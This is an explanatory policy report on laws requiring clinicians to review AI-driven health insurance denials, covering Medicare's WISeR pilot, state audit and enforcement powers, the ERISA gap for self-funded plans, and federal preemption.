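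Insurers didn't have to publish how many denials people appealed, so nobody can use these metrics to calculate even limits like those given earlier. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have received no appeals. CMS has proposed requiring these counts, but not a breakdown by service. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

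### California's independent reviews

The figures above mostly cover appeals that insurers decided themselves. California's independent medical review, the state's version of external review, provides an outside check. *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*, a dataset from the state's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), contains every decision since 2001. DMHC reports that about 73% of reviews in 2024, the year before SB 1120 took effect, ended with the patient receiving the service. That figure may include cases in which the plan reversed its denial before the reviewer decided.

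A change in this rate after 2024 would not show whether SB 1120 worked. If the law led clinicians to catch the most obvious mistakes, the remaining denials would be closer calls, and the overturn rate could fall. It could also fall if plans made as many mistakes as before but more patients with weak cases asked for a review. California's mandate also long predates SB 1120, so it was already in force in 2024.

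Overturn rates also differ greatly between systems and change from year to year. In California's separate system for injured workers, independent reviewers overturned 10.2% of treatment denials in 2025, down from 12.7% in 2024, according to the state's Department of Industrial Relations. The gap between 10% and 73% is probably due more to the two systems' treatment guidelines and to who asks for a review than to the quality of the original decisions.

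### How to isolate a mandate's effect

None of these records compares states that have a mandate with states that don't. A useful comparison could start from the fact that state laws generally don't reach employers' self-funded plans, as KFF explains. Researchers could measure wrongful denials in state-regulated and self-funded plans in the same state, before and after a new law takes effect:

effect of the law = change in state-regulated plans − change in self-funded plans.

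Suppose wrongful denials fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 requests in state-regulated plans and from 10 to 9 in self-funded ones. The law's estimated effect would be two fewer wrongful denials per 1,000 requests. Repeating the calculation in a state with no new law would help rule out other causes of the difference between the two kinds of plan.

Overturn rates can't measure errors, so independent physicians would have to judge a random sample of denials, as in the inspector general's audit. Researchers should count wrongful denials per 1,000 requests rather than as a share of denials. Otherwise, a law that reduced justified and wrongful denials by the same proportion would seem to have no effect. The sample should also include requests that lapsed without a decision, in case insurers replaced denials with demands for paperwork.

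The data would be hard to get because self-funded plans' prior authorisation records aren't public. The comparison could also underestimate the effect if an insurer uses the same software for both kinds of plan and changes its process for both.

A new law may also change little, because the NAIC survey suggests that few insurers automate denials. If so, a result near zero would show that the law was redundant, but not whether clinicians' reviews are useful.

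To test the reviews, an insurer could record the software's proposed decision before a clinician opens the file. Independent physicians would then judge a random sample of files without knowing what the software or the clinician had decided. The review's benefit is the number of wrongful denials the clinician prevented, and its drawbacks include any justified denials the clinician overturned. The test would not require anyone to receive an automated denial. However, it would miss one possible benefit of a mandate, because an insurer that has to pay for every review may already have set its software to propose fewer denials.

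## What has happened in Medicare's pilot of AI review with clinician approval?

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require prior authorisation for only a short list of services. In January 2026, CMS extended the requirement to 13 types of service in six states through a pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Private companies review the requests with AI, but a clinician must review any request before they refuse it on medical grounds. The pilot is therefore a large public trial of a one-sided mandate, which requires human review only for refusals. A lawsuit has made some of the pilot's internal records public.

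For the pilot, CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and epidural steroid injections. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that waste makes up 25% of American health spending. It also reports that Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient services fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, partly because of prior authorisation.

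The pilot uses one company in each of its six states. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The pilot runs until the end of 2031. KFF estimated that it would cover 207,500 people in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

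### From request to decision

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor in the sciatica example can request authorisation before giving the injection, or give the injection first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the doctor gives the injection first, they have 45 days to send the patient's records after the company requests them, and the company has three days to decide after receiving them.

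If the doctor requests authorisation, the company compares the file with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. It should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval, which CMS calls a provisional affirmation, is valid for 120 days. Before issuing a non-affirmation, the company must have a clinician review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria.

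A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask for a peer-to-peer call. The company then has 24 hours after the call to decide. The doctor can also give the injection despite the refusal. Medicare then denies the claim without another review, and the doctor or patient can appeal.

| Outcome | Must a clinician review the file first? | Can the company earn a payment? |
|---|---|---|
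| Provisional affirmation | No | No |
| Non-affirmation because the request fails the coverage criteria | Yes | Yes, if the refusal stands |
| Non-affirmation because of technical errors | CMS's documents differ | CMS's documents differ |
| Dismissal | No | No |
| Denial of a claim after treatment, based on the records | Yes | Yes, if the denial stands |

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a medical review for every non-affirmation. However, the guide separately lets companies refuse requests that contain technical errors or are "otherwise insufficient", without mentioning a clinician. A company could treat the missing explanation in the sciatica file as a paperwork problem or as a failure to meet the criteria. Under the guide's wording, that choice might determine whether a clinician sees the file.

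Companies can dismiss a request if the patient's Medicare number is missing, the service is outside the pilot or the request is a duplicate. Nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical necessity. This is harmless when the service didn't need authorisation, but a patient whose doctor mistyped a number has to wait while the doctor submits a new request. A WISeR company earns nothing from a dismissal, unlike an insurer that saves money when a request lapses.

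The rules for approvals are looser. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Doctors can skip review altogether if they have submitted at least ten requests and the company has approved at least 90% of them. Companies may lower the 90% threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets it at 80%.

### How CMS pays the companies

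CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its refusals avert. For a refused prior authorisation request, the formula is

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient received the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for the service Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount stops the company from earning from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for the quarter.

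Suppose the benchmark for the injection is $1,000, the discount is 10% and the company's quality score is in the middle band. A refusal that stands earns the company

$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.95 = $213.75.

The company earns nothing when it approves a request, and it also supplies the clinician who has to confirm a refusal. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

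This arrangement has attracted the most criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that it creates a financial incentive to deny care. The group sued CMS in March for records of the pilot and published the first large batch in September (EFF, 2026). Kevin Mehta, a health technology consultant, told Think Global Health that the pilot has a "structurally biased compensation design".

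CMS replies that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if an appeal of the denied claim succeeds. It receives at most one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also says it will audit decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company for poor performance.

The threat of removal is a much stronger safeguard than the quality multiplier, if CMS is willing to use it. In the example, the best and worst multipliers differ by only $22.50 per refusal. The multiplier applies to all of a company's payments for the quarter, but a company with the worst score could make up the loss by issuing 12% more refusals that stand.

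The loss of payment after an appeal also leaves some patients unprotected. Only a denied claim can be appealed, so the doctor must first provide care that the company has refused to authorise. If the sciatica patient gives up on the injection, there is no claim, and the company keeps its $213.75.

Unlimited resubmission is a better safeguard because the doctor can use it before treatment. In an invented example, each clinician review costs the company $50. A wrongful refusal that stands earns the company $163.75 after the cost of the review, while one that a second review reverses costs it $100. The company would then profit from wrongful refusals if more than about 38% of them stood. The example shows only that the incentive can exist, and no public evidence shows that a company has acted on it.

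### The first three months

CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and began it about six months later. According to EFF, Innovaccer warned the agency about a month before the launch that its software would lack important functions and that it hadn't fully tested the system. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The rules allowed this because they require a clinician only for refusals.

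Hanson quotes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On February 6, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | By February 27, CMS had learned that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined about a month late, and that the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
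| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its portal missed a January 5 deadline and an extended deadline of February 5 | No written reply in the released records |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the released records |

Virtix acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). CMS also ordered it to submit a corrective action plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings in that action concerned timeliness and operations, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

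Delays sometimes continued after approval. Doctors need a tracking number, generated by a separate contractor, to claim payment. PYMNTS reports that Medicare refused to pay some doctors in Arizona for authorised care because their tracking numbers hadn't arrived. RISE's *New report*, a trade summary of reporting by the Washington Post's research service, says doctors also faced long waits for peer-to-peer calls.

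The most detailed account of the effect on patients is an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals said patients used to have these procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight weeks. The survey covers a single state, and hospitals have their own reasons to dislike the extra paperwork. The responses also cover the launch period, so they may not describe the pilot today.

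The Office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, published the survey in a report that also describes the wait of a patient named Edgerly. Virtix refused him an epidural injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but his doctor's practice wouldn't accept this while it was contesting the refusal.

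Experience in Texas seems to have been better. The Texas Medical Association, which represents physicians, published an article titled *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, in which Cohere says it approves most online requests in real time.

### How many requests the companies approved

Cohere approved about 62% of Texas requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's summary of Washington Post reporting. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that Cohere didn't approve at first (22 of every 38).

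What this means for the mandate depends on when the physicians reviewed the requests. If they reviewed them before Cohere issued any refusal, clinicians often approved requests that the software couldn't, as the mandate intends. If they reviewed them after a refusal, a clinician should already have confirmed each refusal, yet 58% were later overturned. Some of those first reviews may have been poor, or the requesting doctors may have supplied missing documents later. The Medicare Policy Initiative describes a review "following initial non-authorization", which favours the second interpretation but doesn't confirm it.

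Even 84% is below Medicare Advantage's usual approval rate of more than 90%. Cohere expects its rate to rise as doctors learn what to submit. CMS should also expect a lower rate if it chose services that doctors overuse, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews.

EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that Virtix and another company together refused more than 20,000. A refusal rate above half deserves investigation, and CMS had itself questioned Virtix's denial patterns. But nobody has published an independent check of the files, so the refusals could reflect incomplete requests, unnecessary treatment or faulty reviews.

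Innovaccer presented its own figures for Ohio in August, in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* slides (2026). It had logged 45,000 cases since May and dismissed about 22% of them, or roughly 9,900. It said it was approving about 80% of cases, presumably excluding dismissals, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. The slides list only some of the reasons for dismissal, including services outside the pilot and ineligible doctors, so they don't show how many patients still needed a decision.

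Humata's chief executive said its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, republished by Local News Matters). This isn't an overall approval rate, because it excludes requests that don't qualify.

Tahir's article also describes two refusals that are more relevant to clinician review. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, had written four times in a patient's file that the patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness as a reason against the procedure. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled the information, but Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any such errors.

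These accounts are unverified and come from the doctors whose requests were refused, and a tired person could make either mistake without software. But a clinician who compared the refusal with the file should have noticed both. If the accounts are accurate, the required review either didn't take place or missed mistakes that were fairly easy to catch.

### Whether patients received less care

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so a general fall in medical care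 is an unlikely explanation.

The effect on people in the pilot may have been larger. Levin-Scherz notes that the counts also include patients who aren't in Medicare. If half the people who receive these injections were in traditional Medicare and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among that half.

The study can't determine whether patients needed the care they didn't receive, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The fall in use also includes more than refusals. Some patients' doctors never asked for approval, as in EviCore's "sentinel effect", and other patients were still waiting for an answer when the six months ended. A company that took longer to answer would therefore appear to have prevented more care.

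### Reviewer numbers, time per case and override rates

The public records contain little about the clinicians. EFF's inventory of the released documents lists the companies' contracts and applications, CMS's guide to quality scoring, and status reports on the number of requests and the speed of decisions. It lists no figures for how many clinicians each company employs, how long they spend on a case or how often they reject the software's recommendation. The applications run to hundreds of pages and could include staffing plans, but neither EFF nor Hanson reports any.

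*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced more than 800 further pages of records in October. *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that EFF still questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. CMS's published answer is that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay, which addresses the reviewers' qualifications but not their time or authority.

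CMS's request for applications said that companies might have to report the number of approvals and refusals, the time each decision took and how often a company reversed its own refusal. The reversal rate would be useful, but it wouldn't show how often clinicians overrode the AI, because it covers only refusals that a clinician had already confirmed. A low rate could mean that a company's clinicians are careful, or that doctors give up after the first refusal.

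In a June letter, members of Congress complained that CMS has not released comprehensive data and requested answers by July 15 (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). According to Healthcare Dive, they asked how long doctors wait for peer-to-peer calls, how many decisions change afterwards, why companies dismiss requests and when CMS will publish its audits.

### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice announcing the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. The ruling didn't stop the pilot, but it let opponents seek repeal under a procedure that prevents a Senate filibuster.

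The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up the repeal resolution sponsored by Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the vote followed party lines. Yet a month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal funding for the pilot and any similar programme in traditional Medicare.

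That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to its replacement. They will have another chance after January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

Opponents also worry that the pilot could expand. EFF found that in a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, told Tahir that CMS is not currently considering changes to the list of services. In April, CMS postponed two of the original services, deep brain stimulation and a type of spinal decompression, to allow more time to prepare.

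### Clinician approval or a poor launch?

Most of the documented failures would have harmed patients whoever made the decisions. Requiring a clinician to approve refusals doesn't help a patient whose approval is delayed by a missing tracking number. Even if Zyter is right that its faults didn't affect clinical review, its patients would still have waited for letters that never came. These failures are good evidence that CMS started the pilot too soon, but they don't help much in judging clinician approval.

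The mandate may still have caused part of the delay. If a company has too few clinicians, proposed refusals will wait in a queue while software approves the clear cases. CMS's letter to Genzeon doesn't show whether clinicians had already decided the 459 cases. CMS could check for such a shortage by comparing how long approvals and refusals take at each company. If refusals are much slower, a shortage of clinicians is a likely cause, because a broken portal should delay both.

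Like the Medicare Advantage records, the pilot can't show what the mandate adds, because every company has to follow it. But it does allow a comparison between companies working under the same rule and payment formula. Virtix refused more than half of its requests in the first three months, while Innovaccer said in August that it was approving about 80%. Some of the gap must come from differences in dates, the mix of services and the quality of doctors' files. Skin substitutes, for instance, need authorisation in only some of the states.

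Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to treat a clinician's confirmation as a uniform standard of review. Medicare patients in Washington and Ohio had the same formal protection, but CMS hasn't published the information that would show whether clinicians in either state used it.

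## Who checks that the review took place, and whom do the rules leave out?

A denial letter with a physician's name on it doesn't show whether that physician read the file. The patient and the treating doctor usually can't find out, so it is mostly up to regulators to detect a review like Dr Lee's, in which she signed without opening the clinical notes. How well they can do this depends on what the law lets them inspect. State regulators also have little power over self-funded plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance.

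### What regulators may inspect

California, Texas and Washington allow different things to be inspected. Under SB 1120, Californian insurers must keep their utilisation review software open to audit. California also requires the state's health plan regulator to check, in its periodic on-site surveys, whether each plan follows the whole law on utilisation review, including the rule that a clinician decides denials. Texas's SB 815 lets the insurance commissioner "audit and inspect at any time" how a company uses automated systems in utilisation review. Washington allows audits only of an insurer's "policies and procedures" for AI, and leaves the insurer to review how well the AI performs.

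Dr Lee's employer probably has a written policy that reviewers must read the notes, so an auditor in Washington who saw only the policy would find nothing wrong. An auditor in California who tested the software might discover that its summary left out page 11, but would need the on-site survey to learn that Dr Lee never opened that page. In Texas, the commissioner could ask her directly how she used the recommendation. These differences are probably smaller in practice, because insurance commissioners also have general powers to examine insurers.

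The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), issued in June, tells insurers that when they use AI for a "consequential decision", the department expects a person "to review and agree with all decisions" before the insurer acts. This wording has no exception for approvals, so read literally it would require a person to confirm an automated approval of an operation, which the state's statute, SB 815, doesn't. But the department doesn't define "consequential" in the bulletin and says it isn't aiming to prescribe specific practices, so insurers in Texas will probably go on automating approvals.

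Many other states rely on a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF. The bulletin covers every type of state-regulated insurance. It tells insurers to adopt written policies and controls for AI, and warns that regulators may ask how they or their vendors developed, tested and audited a model, and what results it produced. The bulletin explains how existing law applies to AI and doesn't itself reserve denials for clinicians. An insurer could therefore comply with it while letting software issue denials, unless the state's utilisation review law required a clinician.

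### What regulators have punished

There is no known fine, order or published audit under the AI-specific state laws. Regulators may have acted without announcing it, and several of the laws are very new or not yet in force.

The closest case is a $500,000 fine that California imposed on Cigna in September 2025. According to Becker's list *12 payers recently fined by states*, the state found that Cigna had denied claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgement. The list doesn't mention SB 1120 or PxDx, and California could have brought such a case under its older rule on physicians. Still, the fine shows that a regulator can investigate a denial and find that no physician exercised the judgement the law requires.

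Maryland used an even more general law to act against automatic downcoding. In March 2026 it fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop the practice, as Hille and Bazos (2026) report in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. The head of the state's medical society said an insurer must pay a claim, deny it with a reason or ask for more information, and may not rewrite the code. Cigna said its policy follows the American Medical Association's guidelines and affects only about 1% of in-network physicians, according to Becker's in *Maryland fines Cigna $80K, demands halt to automatic downcoding*.

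Most of the other fines on Becker's 2025 list concern faults a regulator can see without knowing how a reviewer worked. Texas fined Oscar $225,000, partly for late decisions and inadequate peer-to-peer reviews. California fined Anthem's Medicaid plan $750,000, partly for sending more than 5,200 denial letters with incorrect information about appeals. A review like Dr Lee's produces a letter that arrives on time with correct information, so this kind of enforcement would miss it.

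Regulators also depend on insurers to answer their questions. DMHC found that Blue Shield of California answered late or inadequately 121 times in eight months of 2024, which hindered the regulator's work on members' complaints. DMHC fined the insurer $800,000, Becker's reports in *Blue Shield of California fined $800K over delayed member complaint resolution*.

Fines may be too small to deter wrongful denials. Washington state's insurance commissioner fined Regence BlueShield $100,000 for incorrectly denying 954 claims, or about $105 each. Cigna once estimated that adding a nerve test to PxDx would save about $135 per denial. An insurer that saved $135 and paid a $105 fine on each wrongful denial would profit even if the regulator caught every one, unless it also had to pay the claims.

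California's statute allows a penalty for each failure, but its section on utilisation review sets no amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime. If the regulator treated each unread file as a separate failure and charged $500 for it, one day of Dr Lee's work (600 files) could cost her employer $300,000. Regulators can also require a company to work with an independent auditor. In January 2026, California imposed this requirement on Anthem Blue Cross for up to four years and fined it $15 million for mishandling members' complaints (DMHC, 2026). Over such a period, an auditor could examine how clinicians review denials, which a fine alone doesn't achieve.

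### Licensing boards, lawsuits and disclosure

A licensing board can discipline the clinician personally. California makes each plan's medical director, who must normally hold a Californian medical licence, responsible for ensuring the review process follows the law. A patient could therefore complain to the board about the director as well as the reviewer named in the letter. But the insurer holds the evidence of what they did, and SB 1120 doesn't require the regulator to pass it to the board.

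Patients who sue can obtain those records, but the process is slow. The trial date in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) is more than four years after the patients sued. KFF notes that every state also bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The state attorney general enforces these laws, and some of the laws also let consumers sue. The laws might apply to an insurer that promised a physician's review and didn't provide one.

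Disclosure laws give the public some information without a lawsuit. Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics, and to tell the state, doctors and patients when they use AI to review requests, according to Becker's in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–2026 session proposed monthly figures for each plan on denials that AI had processed or reviewed "at any point". The figures would include denials where AI only read a faxed request as well as those where it recommended the denial. They would show how widely insurers use AI, but not whether clinicians check its work.

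### What the logs could show

Four kinds of evidence from an insurer's logs would help a regulator find out.

An average review time of 48 seconds per case is a warning sign, but a longer average doesn't prove that anyone read the files. A better check is whether reviewers spend longer on long files than on short ones. If Dr Lee spends 48 seconds on both a three-page file and a 60-page file, she can't be reading both.

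Reviewers' override rates are easier to compare when the insurer assigns files at random, because all reviewers should then see about the same share of wrong AI recommendations. If most reviewers reject 6% of recommendations and one rejects 0.2%, the difference probably comes from how that person works. Without random assignment, that reviewer may just have easier cases.

If the clinician never changes the software's draft, or the stated reasons never mention a fact that appears only in the clinical notes, that suggests nobody read the files. Identical sentences in 1,000 letters are weaker evidence, because insurers have good reasons to use templates.

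A regulator could run the planted-error test described earlier on altered copies of old files, so that no patient's care depends on the result.

A low override rate alone doesn't prove anything, because the model may simply be right. With *a* as the model's accuracy, *c* as the share of its errors caught and *f* as the share of correct denials overturned, as before,

override rate = (1 − *a*)*c* + *af*.

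Very different reviewers can have the same rate. Each row of this invented example covers 1,000 proposed denials.

| Reviewer | Wrong denials proposed | Wrong denials overturned | Correct denials overturned | Override rate | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error of an accurate model | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Catches a tenth of a poor model's errors | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
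| Overturns files at random | 50 | 1 | 19 | 2% | 49 |

Planted errors would separate these reviewers, because the regulator knows which recommendations are wrong. Their expected catch rates are 100%, 10% and 2%.

### Forty planted errors

Suppose a reviewer sees 40 planted errors and catches four. The catch rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%. Even this small sample is enough to rule out a good reviewer, because someone who caught half of all errors on average would catch four or fewer out of 40 only about once in 11 million tests.

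If 5% of the model's proposed denials are wrong, there are 50 wrong denials in every 1,000, and this reviewer would let about 45 of them through. The test also needs to include correct denials, since a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all 40 errors. If this reviewer also overturned 10% of the correct denials, they would be doing no better than chance.

The planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who meet them often will become more suspicious than usual. If one file in 50 contained a planted error, the test would require 2,000 files. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each file would need 50 eight-hour days, but only eight hours of that would go to the 40 files with planted errors.

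A regulator that wants to judge the insurer as a whole can plant far fewer errors per reviewer. UnitedHealth says it has about 122 medical directors. Planting five errors for each director would give a sample of about 610, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about four percentage points if the directors perform similarly.

A low score doesn't show whose fault it is. If one reviewer catches 10% of the planted errors and colleagues catch 70%, the insurer may need to retrain that person. If everyone catches about 10%, the more likely causes are a misleading summary or too little time, and punishing individuals would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. None of the state laws compared earlier expressly requires insurers to plant errors, but SB 1120 requires them to review their software's "performance, use, and outcomes" periodically, and planting errors would be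 a sensible way to do that.

### The gap for self-funded employer plans

Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying health insurance, and hire an insurer to run the plan. A worker in one of these self-funded plans may have far fewer protections than a neighbour whose plan is subject to state law, even if both carry cards from the same insurer.

The reason is ERISA, the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which works in three steps:

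1. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" private employers' benefit plans.
2. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. This exception is why the judge in *Kisting-Leung* let the claim under California's rule proceed.
3. It forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't help workers in those plans.

ERISA's own claims regulation requires a plan to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal against a denial that involved medical judgement, but not when it makes the first denial. If the sciatica patient works for a company with a self-funded plan, software alone could refuse the injection, and a clinician would become involved only if the patient appealed. The plan may promise more in its documents, as allegedly happened in the UMR case. KFF adds that ERISA requires those who run a plan to act in members' best interests,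 but that courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans.

| Type of coverage | Must a clinician or other expert review or decide a first denial on medical grounds? |
|---|---|
| State-regulated private plan | Yes, in states with a mandate |
| Private employer's self-funded plan | No, unless the plan promises it |
| Plan for state employees | Depends on the state |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes |
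| Medicaid managed care | Yes |
| Fee-for-service Medicaid | No equivalent federal rule, though a state may have one |

State laws have smaller gaps too. Washington's legislature left Medicaid managed care out of its 2026 act but wrote that it intends to add the programme "as soon as feasible". Almost all the state laws apply only to judgements about medical necessity, KFF notes, so they may not stop software from deciding that a plan excludes a treatment.

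Employers could close much of the ERISA gap by writing a clinician requirement into their contracts. In September 2026 Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced AI regulations for the health plans the state offers as an employer and urged legislators to enact similar ones for all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A private employer has less reason to set such rules if stricter reviews would raise its own medical bills.

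### Oliva's proposal to regulate the software

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, suggests that states protect people in self-funded plans by regulating coverage algorithms as products, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates high-risk medical devices. The duties would fall on the vendor, so the same rules would apply whichever plan bought the software. Her article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, is due to appear in the Michigan Law Review in 2027, and Monahan (2026) reviews it in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

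Under Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act, a vendor would have to validate an algorithm before any plan could use it. A new state office, with data scientists, biostatisticians and civil rights lawyers on its staff, would then monitor it in use. Vendors would have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue. Oliva argues that driving a clinically unsound algorithm off the market would be "a regulatory success", in reply to the objection that the Act would stifle innovation.

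The legal argument is that ERISA doesn't override laws of general application merely because they affect benefit plans. States tax employers and regulate pharmacies, for example, although benefit plans deal with both. Oliva argues that a safety law for software belongs in the same category. A court might disagree, because a tax applies to many kinds of business, whereas this law would cover only software that decides health benefits, and deciding benefits is close to a plan's core function.

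Oliva accepts that the case law is unpredictable, but argues that even if a court exempted self-funded employer plans, the act would still apply to government and church plans, insured employer plans, Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage. She may be too optimistic about Medicare Advantage, since the judge in *Lokken* ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims.

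Her proposal provides for checking the model, not the individual decisions that a human-approval mandate covers. A validated model could still make the mistake about the sciatica patient's therapy, and the act, as Monahan describes it, would not require a clinician to look for that mistake. Without her proposal, though, self-funded plans may realistically have neither safeguard.

### Could federal law override the states?

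In December 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order can't itself override state law, but the group expects the threat of a lawsuit to push states towards weaker rules.

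Congress can override state laws, and in 2026 the administration published recommendations, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, asking it to pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework would keep general state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers. KFF says the framework contains no recommendations specific to health care, so it is unclear whether a rule that a clinician must decide denials would count as cumbersome AI regulation or as ordinary consumer protection.

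Members of Congress have since drafted two bills that would limit state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws on AI *development* for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

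A human-approval mandate would have a good chance of surviving the House draft, because it regulates who may deny care rather than how models are developed. Oliva's act would be more likely to be preempted, because it places duties on software vendors, which helps it avoid ERISA but makes it look more like a law on AI development. The Senate draft could be a greater threat to both, depending on how it defines a state AI law.

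Supporters of a single national standard argue that differing state rules burden companies and make the United States less competitive. KFF adds that one standard could be easier for the public to understand. An insurer that operates in California, Texas and Washington has to follow three definitions of the technology and three rules on delay. The best argument for federal action is that Congress can protect workers in self-funded plans, which states mostly can't.

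States reply that they have traditionally regulated insurance and that no comparable federal standard exists to replace their laws. KFF warns that the current administration's preference for deregulation could mean lax oversight. State protections also have support from both parties. SB 815 passed the Texas Senate 30–0 and the House 116–13, and no one voted against Washington's act.

Congress could set a national standard without cancelling state laws. The Affordable Care Act set minimum federal rules for appeals in private health plans. Congress could likewise require a clinician to decide every first denial on medical grounds, including in self-funded plans, and let states add stricter rules and inspections. Insurers would then still face different requirements in different states, which supporters of pre-emption mainly want to end.

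## How do other regulated decisions handle human approval?

American insurance mandates require a person to approve a denial before it takes effect. Other rules on automated decisions differ on which decisions need human review, when it must happen, and what the reviewer must be able to do. Some define what counts as a real review more precisely than most insurance laws do. Others require human review only after the decision, or not at all.

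### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions in every industry. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Unlike a one-sided mandate, it doesn't single out refusals.

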